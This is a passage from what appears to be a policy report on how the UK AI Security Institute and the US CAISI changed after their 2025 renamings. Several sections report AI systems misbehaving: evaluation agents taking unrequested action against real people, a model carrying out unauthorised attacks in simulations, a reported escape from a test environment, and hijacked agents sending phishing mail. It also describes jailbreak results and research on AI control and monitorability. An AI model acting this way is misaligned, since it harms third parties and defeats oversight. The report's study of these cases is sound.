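Much of this restated Biden's policy. The October memorandum had already put the centre in charge of unclassified testing and made it the government's primary contact with developers. Lutnick called it "industry's primary point of contact" in the government, making it a way for companies to reach the government rather than the other way round. He also extended its role to joint research on how to harness and secure commercial AI. The centre kept its links with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, most of which already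 sat on its TRAINS taskforce.

The new material was mostly about other countries. Lutnick told the centre to assess the abilities of adversaries' AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and "the state of international AI competition". It was also to look for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and foreign influence on users, and to work with the Commerce bureau that runs export controls. These tasks are intelligence analysis as much as safety testing, but they use some of a safety tester's skills, since a team that can measure how well an American model hacks can also test a Chinese one.

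The word "demonstrable" affects loss-of-control work more than any other in the statement. A strict reading excludes dangers that no test has yet shown, and many accounts of losing control of AI concern systems that do not exist yet. But testers can already demonstrate whether a model copies itself or deceives its operator. "Such as" also leaves the list open, so the centre's staff could continue testing autonomy without contradicting Lutnick, though they could not cite his statement as a reason to do so.

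The change was sharper for international partners. Lutnick mentioned neither the UK institute nor the international network of institutes. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) contrasted his instruction to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" with the institute's earlier work alongside allies. That task was diplomatic work, and the draft that Axios described a few days earlier had apparently kept the centre's existing international duties.

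Lutnick justified the change by complaining that national security had long served as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", but the institute had no power to censor or regulate anyone. He added that standards would no longer limit innovators and that the centre would keep AI systems secure to "our national security standards". Carvao (2025), a technology policy researcher at Harvard, called this passage somewhat contradictory. CIO Dive asked the department how the new body would differ from the old one and received no immediate reply.

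A week later, NIST's acting director, Craig Burkhardt, presented the change to the agency's outside advisers. His slide (NIST, 2025) covered the centre's role as industry's contact and its continued place within NIST, but left out censorship, foreign regulation and competition with adversaries. The slide was only a summary, but the points he included were the ones a standards agency would have found easiest to accept.

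### The AI Action Plan

On 23 July the White House published the plan that Trump had ordered in January. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy in a Georgetown University archive of AI policy documents, lists "recommended policy actions", many with a named lead agency. These were recommendations, so the centre still needed money and staff to carry them out.

Misuse testing became broader. According to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), the White House wanted the centre to lead evaluations of frontier models for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, and for new security vulnerabilities. Lutnick had named only three fields, and Biden's memorandum had left the lead on nuclear risk to the Department of Energy. The plan also called for the government to recruit leading AI researchers into the centre and other agencies,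 five months after NIST prepared to dismiss most of the centre's staff.

The guidance work grew in the same way. The centre was to help other agencies run their own evaluations and to bring those agencies together with researchers at least twice a year. It would also help write security standards for data centres that handle sensitive government work. ANSI (2025) highlighted another task, preparing cyber incident response teams for failures of AI systems.

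Seven weeks after Lutnick omitted any mention of loss of control, the White House gave the centre an official reason to work on it again, under a different description. It proposed that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research funder, lead a programme with the centre and the National Science Foundation on interpretability, AI control and robustness. Interpretability is the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, and the House committee described control as "ensuring AI systems remain in human control". The White House's practical reason was that the armed forces cannot rely on systems whose behaviour nobody can predict.

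The White House told NIST to remove misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It also told the centre to test Chinese models for censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. Such tests measure political slant in a model's answers, which would have counted as societal-impact work in 2024. The administration was willing to measure bias in Chinese models, and few Americans would object to the findings.

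### "Security" in London, "standards and innovation" in Washington

The new names differ more than the mandates do, and "AI Security Institute" would have described the American body about as well as the British one. Lutnick's statement used the phrase "national security" four times and the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. The centre's main tests, for help with cyber-attacks and with biological and chemical weapons, were also the core of the British list.

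Each government chose a name that suited its situation. The British name referred to the threats that ministers wanted the public to associate with the institute. In the American name, "Standards" referred to the work that NIST had done for more than a century and that Lutnick had praised at his hearing. "Innovation" was the administration's priority, and its inclusion signalled to companies that the centre would not slow them down. Peter Kyle gave British companies the same reassurance in his Munich speech, but the British name did not include it.

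Kyle had openly excluded bias from the British institute's work and kept loss of control as part of it, while Lutnick mentioned neither. British ministers insisted that the work would not change. Lutnick announced a "reform" and blamed his predecessors, although he kept most of their work on testing. The two governments differed most over allies. Kyle promised to share research with them, while Lutnick told the centre to argue against foreign governments' rules, which could in principle include British ones.

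### A change of priorities or a change of label

Carvao (2025) argued in July that the renaming was "a mark of a deeper change in national priorities", away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards speed and competitiveness. The strongest evidence for this view is that Lutnick dropped individual rights and allied institutes from the mandate and made competition with China a large part of it. The White House then ordered changes to NIST's written guidance to match. The revised language for research partners in March also suggests that more than the name changed.

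There is also good evidence that the change was mostly a new label. In the draft that Axios reported in May, the duties stayed largely the same while the name was still "Safety and Leadership", so officials had apparently settled most of the work before they settled the name. The House Science Committee later said Lutnick's announcement was in line with the evaluation centre its members had proposed in 2024. The Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, which had both signed the October letter, welcomed the new centre. NIST did not remove "Safety" from the name of the centre's consortium until May 2026, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported.

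Each view is right about some of the institute's functions. Lutnick mostly renamed existing work on misuse testing, voluntary access and guidelines, but he changed the priorities for societal impacts and international cooperation. The June statement and the July plan gave conflicting signals about loss of control. Axios suggested in May that the resources given to NIST would be a better guide than the name, and by then the administration had already proposed cutting them.

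## What the UK institute did under its new name, 2025 to 2026

By December 2026 the UK institute had more money, more researchers and more published work than when ministers renamed it. None of its publications after the renaming mentioned bias in the title, a subject ministers had ruled out. Parliament had still not given the institute any duties or powers.

### Money, staff and mission

The AI Security Institute's website lists funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, roughly triple the team of just over 30 that it reported in May 2024. Funding growth is harder to measure because the early figures conflict, but £66 million is about a third more than the £50 million a year that CSIS reported in 2024. The institute also has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion, up from £300 million in 2023. It shares those machines with other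 users, so their value is not part of its budget.

The website may be slightly out of date, because in early December 2026 it still listed the institute under the science department after the institute had moved to the Cabinet Office. The institute may also receive more money. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the latest Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but it did not say how much of this the institute would receive.

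The mission statement also changed. In 2023 the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity". The AI Security Institute now states on the government's website that it aims "to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", and that it develops and tests mitigations. Governments are now the intended users of the work, which includes mitigating risks as well as measuring them. The word "security" appears in the statement only in the institute's name. In December 2025, ten months after the renaming, the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* still described it as dedicated to "AI safety and security research".

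### Hacking, weapons and crime

The institute's most visible growth was in testing whether models can carry out cyber-attacks. Much of this work uses cyber ranges, which the institute describes as simulated networks whose weaknesses an attacker must exploit in sequence. A range is harder than a set of separate hacking exercises because the model has to plan a long attack and recover when a step fails. In early 2026 the institute tested seven models on two ranges it had built.

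The institute also tracked the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete unaided. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

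No model had finished The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a small company network with weak defences, until Claude Mythos Preview did so in April 2026. The institute responded by building harder simulated networks, known as ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute had planted a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges. It planted none in Zero Energy, to test whether a model could find its own way in, according to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute built the range with the security firm SpecterOps over five months and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

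The institute tested three OpenAI models and published the results on 1 December 2026.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Besides applying known techniques, the two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its ranges before. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) called the results evidence of "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026".

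Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe what a member of the public could do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that nobody was watching the network and responding, and that a configuration error gave the models more internal access at the start than intended. The network was also smaller than most companies' networks. The models still had no login details or internet connection. Twelve successes show that the model can break into this network reliably, but not what share of other networks it could enter. In the next version, the institute plans to test attackers who start outside the network separately from those who already have a foothold.

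In August 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unrequested action against real people and organisations. Testers had given the agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, tightened internet access and began to monitor evaluations in real time. By 1 October it could resume most of its evaluations, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pause does not count as a reduction in the work, because it was short and the December result came after it.

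There is much less evidence about the institute's work on chemical and biological weapons. The institute included both fields in its Trends Report, and in October 2026 it published two studies of biological AI tools. One examined whether coding agents could rebuild such tools from published descriptions, which matters because developers sometimes restrict access to the originals. But the example research areas on the institute's website include cyber misuse and not chemistry or biology. The institute may be doing less of this work, but it is more likely to be keeping most of it private, since the details could help an attacker and it has announced no cut.

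The institute has published little from the criminal misuse team promised in February 2025. In mid-2025 it described how it would track criminal uses of AI. In December it published its approach to AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and in early 2026 a way to measure how much text-based models help in three scenarios of fraud and cybercrime. It has not published the team's size or budget. Criminal misuse was a new subject for the institute, so even this small output widens its work on misuse.

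### Losing control of AI

Ministers left loss of control out of the press release announcing the new name, but the institute returned to the subject within a month, on 11 March 2025, when it set out its approach to technical solutions for both misuse and loss of control. It published a research agenda on 6 May. Three of the seven example research areas on its website concern loss of control: alignment, control (how people can oversee a system that is not fully aligned) and autonomy, which covers much the same abilities as the 2023 loss-of-control heading.

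The published work matches the agenda. In spring 2025 the institute released RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself without help. That October it released a software library for AI control experiments. In November it described alignment tests of several Claude models, including a version of Opus 4.5 that Anthropic had not yet released. By April 2026 it was testing whether models would sabotage AI safety research. In September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

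The institute also funds alignment research by outside researchers. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a grant fund with about £15 million from a coalition that included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the philanthropic body Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. On 19 February 2026 it announced the first 60 projects and said that new partners, including OpenAI and Microsoft, had raised the total to £27 million. Some of the companies whose models the institute tests therefore help fund a programme it runs. The money does not pay the institute's testers, which reduces the conflict of interest but does not remove it.

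In May 2026 the institute published *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), which used 25 interviews with experts from AI developers, government, universities and non-profit groups to examine how people's ability to audit, monitor and investigate AI systems might change. It predicted that the foundations of oversight would erode unless somebody intervened. The institute then began tracking the properties that oversight depends on in its tests of unreleased models. In December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the team had anticipated. The institute calls the subject a priority in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, 2026).

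On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) also wrote to Andy Burnham, by then the prime minister, about the growing risks, and he had the letter published the next day. According to the Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the letter warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work on more powerful systems. The institute had expanded its loss-of-control research under the new name, which many critics had taken as a sign that this research would end.

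### Testing safeguards

The institute published principles for evaluating safeguards ten days before the renaming. In May 2025 it added a worked example of how a developer could argue that its protections against misuse are adequate. It then studied, with the National Cyber Security Centre, how well the methods software companies use to receive reports of security flaws would work for flaws in AI safeguards. In September 2025 it described voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI to find and fix such flaws.

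In February 2026 the institute reported an automated attack method that succeeded against the best-defended systems. In October it examined whether developers can make openly released protein models safer by removing dangerous material from their training data. The filtering was effective and selective, but further training could undo it, which matters because developers cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

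The institute does not publish how many people work on safeguards or how much it spends on them, but the growth in its published studies and its work with developers suggests that this work has expanded. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, citing the science department's annual report.

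### Bias, persuasion and work

The institute has published no blog post with a title about bias or discrimination since February 2025, but it published none in 2024 either, so the titles alone do not show that any work stopped. A study can also cover these subjects without mentioning them in its title.

Most of the other subjects under the 2023 heading of societal impacts continued under the names "human influence" and "societal resilience". In September 2025 the institute reported a large study of whether chatbots inform or mislead voters. In December *Science* published the institute's research on political persuasion by chatbots. In experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, the researchers found that the methods that made models most persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Studies in 2026 covered sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, and whether AI systems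 disclose that they are AI when people ask. All of this work falls within the institute's original mandate.

In April 2025 the institute announced 20 grants for research on societal resilience, meaning how institutions and the public cope as AI spreads. It had opened the call for these grants before the renaming. In early 2026 it worked with the government's new Future of Work Unit on a pilot study of how much AI raises productivity in workplace tasks. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute had asked in 2025 for somebody to study effects on jobs, and the UK institute has at least begun to.

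The institute's staff list now lists Christopher Summerfield, who led its societal-impact research in 2024, as one of its two research directors. This is also evidence against the idea that ministers emptied that part of the institute.

Peter Kyle had cited two departmental programmes as dealing with bias. One, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, had chosen its winners in May 2024, nine months before he cited it. The other, the department's work on AI assurance, continued. In September 2025 the department published a plan to develop a market of independent firms that check AI systems, and promised £11 million for new methods. Such firms may test a recruitment tool for discrimination if a client asks them to, but no public body has announced that it now tests frontier models for bias before release.

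The gap in the law also remained for some time after the renaming. In July 2025, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) still called for updated legal frameworks on discrimination by AI. On the available evidence, the institute narrowed its societal-impact work, and no other body took over the part it gave up.

### Guidance and access to models

The institute had no standards to write in 2023, and for the next two years the closest it came was software and advice on methods. In June 2026 it released more of the software behind its evaluations, in addition to Inspect. It took a larger step on 12 October 2026, when it published its view of the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need. *AI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) described the publication as technical guidance on gaps in how developers train and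 evaluate models. The same day, the government announced a wider package in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), issued jointly by the Cabinet Office and the institute.

At the end of November, Burnham's office said the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next meeting of the G20 group of large economies. Doing so would take the institute well beyond its original role. The standards had not appeared by early December, so its role has expanded only modestly so far.

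The institute has gained wider access to unreleased models, but that access is no more secure than before. In December 2025 it signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind. In 2026 it began working with ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, then in May signed an agreement with Microsoft covering tests of high-risk capabilities, safeguards and societal resilience. The institute says it has privileged access to how some companies develop their models, which can reveal more than the finished product does.

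Limited testing time is a separate problem. The institute ran GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November 2026, and OpenAI published its safety documentation for the model on 17 November. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that some testers were getting far less time with models before release, though it did not single out the British institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argued in November that the institute's way of working was under threat because it relies on companies' goodwill. The signed agreements and continued tests still count as an expansion, but a developer could stop cooperating at any time.

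### What the institute publishes

The institute's blog lists 23 posts from 2024, 33 from 2025 and 41 from 1 January to 26 October 2026. The number of posts is a poor measure of their quality, and some only announce partnerships. But the content also became more specific. In May 2024 the institute replaced the names of the models it tested with colours, while by 2026 it was regularly publishing results for named models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview.

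This applied to Chinese models as well. Kyle had said in Munich that the government could not publicly discuss its tests of them. In July 2026 the institute nevertheless published a comparison in which the openly available models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. It and the US centre also published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3.

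The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) is the broadest of its publications. The first edition, published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. It reports that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from about a tenth in early 2024. It also covers social effects, including a survey which found that a third of British participants had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year. The report's cover has the words "safety", "security" and "opportunity" on it.

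Outsiders still see only what the institute chooses to release. Its reports to developers are usually private, and ministers have said it shares some findings with allies. Its work on weapons and with the Home Office is the most likely to stay hidden, so we can infer little from a lack of publications on it. The institute did disclose its own failed cyber evaluation, which is some evidence that it does not hide everything embarrassing.

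### The network without "safety" in its name

By February 2026 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The founding members had agreed to cooperate on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at different stages of development. The new name describes a narrower, more technical task, and the published work fits it. In July 2025, before the name changed, members jointly tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats. Since the change they have published papers on good practice in evaluation and open questions in measurement, and they met in Seoul in July 2026.

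Members that disagree about regulation can more easily stay together in a technical network, but such a network also gives them less reason to agree on what to do about a dangerous result.

The institute gained partners outside the network. In May 2026 it agreed to share research with the new Australian AI Safety Institute, which uses the name Britain gave up. Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on advanced AI in June. The UK institute still provided the secretariat for the international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio. International cooperation therefore stayed at about the same scale or grew somewhat, though the network's purpose was narrower.

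### No duties or powers in law

Ministers did not deliver the law they had promised. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether Kyle planned to give the institute statutory powers, his junior minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use. *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, noted that the speech in May 2026 contained no dedicated AI bill. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported in October that the government intended to change some legislation, but this stated intention did not itself give the institute any authority.

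In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report listed ten gaps in the British system, including the lack of statutory powers to access models, compulsory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous work. The institute therefore still had no basis in law in December 2026.

### The UK outcomes

In the table, "strong" evidence means that several publications agree with each other or with figures for money or staff. "Moderate" evidence points one way but does not show all of the work. "Weak" evidence rests mainly on promises or on a single publication.

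| Function | Outcome by December 2026 | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse testing | Expanded | Harder cyber ranges, more models tested, new work on fraud and child sexual abuse | Strong for cyber; weak for chemical and biological weapons |
| Loss-of-control and alignment research | Expanded | A published agenda, 60 grants from a £27 million fund, repeated tests of new models | Strong |
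| Safeguard testing | Expanded | Joint work with developers and studies of more kinds of defence; no figures for staff or money | Moderate |
| Societal-impact work | Narrowed | Ministers excluded bias and no later title mentions it; work on persuasion, voters and jobs went on | Moderate |
| Guidelines and standards | Expanded modestly | Technical guidance in October 2026; international standards promised but not yet published | Weak |
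| Access to unreleased models | Expanded, still voluntary | New agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft; tests before release continue | Moderate |
| Publication of results | Expanded | More posts each year, results for named models, the Trends Report | Strong |
| International cooperation | Kept | New partners and joint tests, but a narrower purpose for the network | Moderate |

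## What the US centre did as CAISI, June 2025 to September 2026

After Howard Lutnick renamed the US centre in June 2025, it tested far more models than it had under President Biden and reached agreements with three more developers. In 2026 it lost two directors within three months, and White House officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its findings.

### More tests on the same appropriation

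Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre in fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the same as in fiscal year 2024. An Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put that amount at about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gave a higher figure, about $15 million, because it included half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading agencies' computer systems. By that figure, the UK institute had almost six times as much money, so the two reports show a similar gap.

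Staff numbers are less certain. Transformer reported that the UK institute had more than three times as many staff as the centre. The UK institute lists over 100 technical staff, so if Transformer was comparing technical staff, the centre had about 30 people, up from around a dozen in 2024. Paul Christiano still worked there, and Transformer described him as head of AI safety a year after the centre dropped "safety" from its name.

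Testing grew much faster than the budget. By the end of October 2024 the centre had completed one test of an unreleased model. By 5 May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of still-unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the second includes tests done after release, but that cannot explain so large a difference.

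### Four evaluations of Chinese models

The public saw few of those results. The centre's most detailed public reports were on Chinese models, which it had to study under the AI Action Plan of July 2025.

| Published | Chinese models | Main comparison | Main capability result | Tested for party propaganda? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Four American models on 19 benchmarks | Behind on almost every benchmark | Yes |
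| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Three American models on eight benchmarks | Behind on hacking and software tasks | Yes |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Three American models on nine benchmarks | About eight months behind | No |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models on two hacking tests | Well behind | No |

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* was the first report and the broadest. It compared DeepSeek's models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The widest gaps were in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than DeepSeek's best.

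The centre also tested security. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to be hijacked, meaning that they abandoned the user's task and followed an attacker's malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

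NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covers a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The model scored 93.1 percent on one mathematics benchmark, slightly above GPT-5, but only 40 percent on a set of hacking exercises where GPT-5 scored 73.5 percent. The centre also found that the model's answers agreed with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points about 26 percent of the time when testers asked in Chinese and 7 percent of the time in English.

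For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the centre combined its benchmarks using a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for examinations. The method gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model's chance of solving the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ). The function σ turns any number into a probability, which is one half when ability and difficulty are equal. The method then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of successes and failures.

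On the resulting scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the DeepSeek model scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points over DeepSeek V4 Pro gives it about 14 times the odds, so it should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

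DeepSeek's own figures put the model level with American models that were two months old, but the centre put it level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old. The centre's tests included non-public material that developers could not have trained their models on. The testers chose the benchmarks before they saw the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that they were running the model correctly.

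The evaluation of Kimi K3 was narrower and quicker. The centre and the UK institute published it a week after the model's release and called it preliminary. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes 41 tasks that required a model to turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into a working attack. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running its own code on the target, while the leading American models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network described earlier, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts and reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

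The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, as the UK institute did in its own range tests. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack.

### Measurement and rivalry

Lutnick presented the first report as a national victory, saying it showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". He made a similar claim about Kimi K3 in July 2026. An anonymous user of the social media site Damus (2026) objected that the test was preliminary and that Kimi K3 had beaten the best earlier model with openly available weights. NIST's account includes both points.

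There is a better case that the centre's reports mixed hazard with trade. In 2025 it measured prices and downloads alongside jailbreaks. A model's popularity does not make it unsafe, though it does affect how many people a flaw can harm, which partly justifies counting downloads. NIST also listed cost among the ways DeepSeek lagged, based on one American model that was 35 percent cheaper for similar performance.

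The measurements seem fair. In May 2026 the centre reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, which went against Lutnick's argument. The choice of which models to evaluate looks more political. The two reports the centre published with the UK institute in late 2024 were on American models, while all four here were on Chinese models and used American ones as the standard of comparison.

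Members of Congress liked the reports partly for this reason. Senator Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, wrote in June that the reports helped businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms".

### Agreements with American developers

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release and to do joint research. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the announcement a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

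Developers frequently gave the centre versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, which let testers measure dangerous abilities directly. The agreements also allowed tests in classified settings, and staff from other agencies could take part through the centre's TRAINS taskforce. NIST reported that the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026. The companies still took part voluntarily.

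Within a week, the Department of Commerce had removed the announcement from its website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the page showed an error message on 11 May and later redirected to the centre's home page. Commerce gave no explanation. The removal did not itself cancel any agreement, and two sources told Transformer in July that the centre was still testing frontier models.

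The centre's testing seems to have had little effect on the government's largest decisions about AI. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer reported that the centre appears to have tested the model involved days before it went offline and that the centre's director received a technical briefing, but that senior officials and business leaders with access to the president made the decision. The centre also played little part when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

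There is also little public evidence that the centre's tests changed the products. In the documents they published with their models, OpenAI (GPT-5.6) and Anthropic (Mythos and Fable) credit the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the US centre with none. The centre may have reported flaws privately, so this is only weak evidence about the quality of its work.

### Agents, standards and the rest of NIST

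The centre's main new area of standards work was AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In February 2026 it began leading NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) described the initiative as covering security, identity and the ability of different agents to work together.

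NIST divided the early work on agent standards between the centre and the Information Technology Laboratory, another part of NIST. The centre asked the public to submit information on agent security by 9 March and planned meetings with particular industries from April. The laboratory wrote a paper on how an agent should prove its identity and what it should be allowed to do, according to Captain Compliance's *NIST Launches Landmark AI Agent Standards Initiative*. The centre was still consulting at this stage and had not yet set any standards.

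NIST's list of the centre's news up to June 2026 includes a technical document (NIST AI 800-4), an agreement with the non-profit OpenMined, and a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the US government's purchasing.

Some of NIST's other AI work resembled the centre's. In July 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) described a service that grades models on exclusive data. At about the same time, NIST announced that its Technology Test and Evaluation Division, which is not part of the centre, would give researchers a closed testbed for evaluation. This work shows that NIST as a whole stayed active in AI measurement, but it does not count towards the centre's record.

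### Loss of control without the name

Lutnick's 2025 statement did not mention loss of control. The AI Action Plan brought back part of the topic, as research on interpretability and control, but the centre's four reports on Chinese models include little on loss of control. None gives results on whether a model deceives its operators, copies itself or resists correction.

Agent hijacking comes closest, because a hijacked agent no longer does what its user wants. But an attacker causes the failure, so it belongs with security. The software tests are relevant because the memorandum of October 2024 had asked the centre to find out whether models could automate the development of other dangerous models. A model would need to be good at programming to do that, though a high programming score alone wouldn't show that it could.

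In August 2026 Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote in a letter that Kimi K3 had escaped from another organisation's test environment and reached the open internet. He quoted a researcher who said the model would follow a goal "by any means necessary". Three weeks earlier, the centre and the UK institute had published an assessment of how well Kimi K3 attacked a network when told to, but it did not cover whether the model would go beyond its instructions.

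The centre may have done more in private, since Christiano still worked there and Transformer's sources said that research had continued. In June a House committee voted to have the centre assess trends in autonomous AI research and development, one of the subjects in Biden's memorandum, but the vote is not evidence of what the staff were already doing.

### April to June 2026

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct the centre, but he was out after four days. According to the department, it had selected someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a different account from the Washington Post, that Burns had to resign after the White House realised he had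 worked for Anthropic.

The Post's account is more convincing because it gives a motive. Earlier in the year the administration had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Burns had listed his job at Anthropic publicly, so Commerce must have known about it. The most likely explanation is that Commerce hired him without the White House's full agreement.

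His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in the first Trump administration and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. He was director when the centre announced its new agreements in May. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reported that by then the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and officials close to the industry were in a "knife fight" over AI policy.

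President Trump settled part of that dispute on 2 June with Executive Order 14409. The order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of advanced models. The director of the NSA would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Companies could voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release.

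The centre was not one of the three agencies, and some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre already did. Biden's memorandum had also put the NSA in charge of classified cyber testing. The new arrangement had a practical weakness, because the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, as the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, pointed out.

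### The halt to public reports

On 9 June, a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models. Budd cites this article, by Amrith Ramkumar, as the source for the halt, and Khanna cites both it and Transformer's later account.

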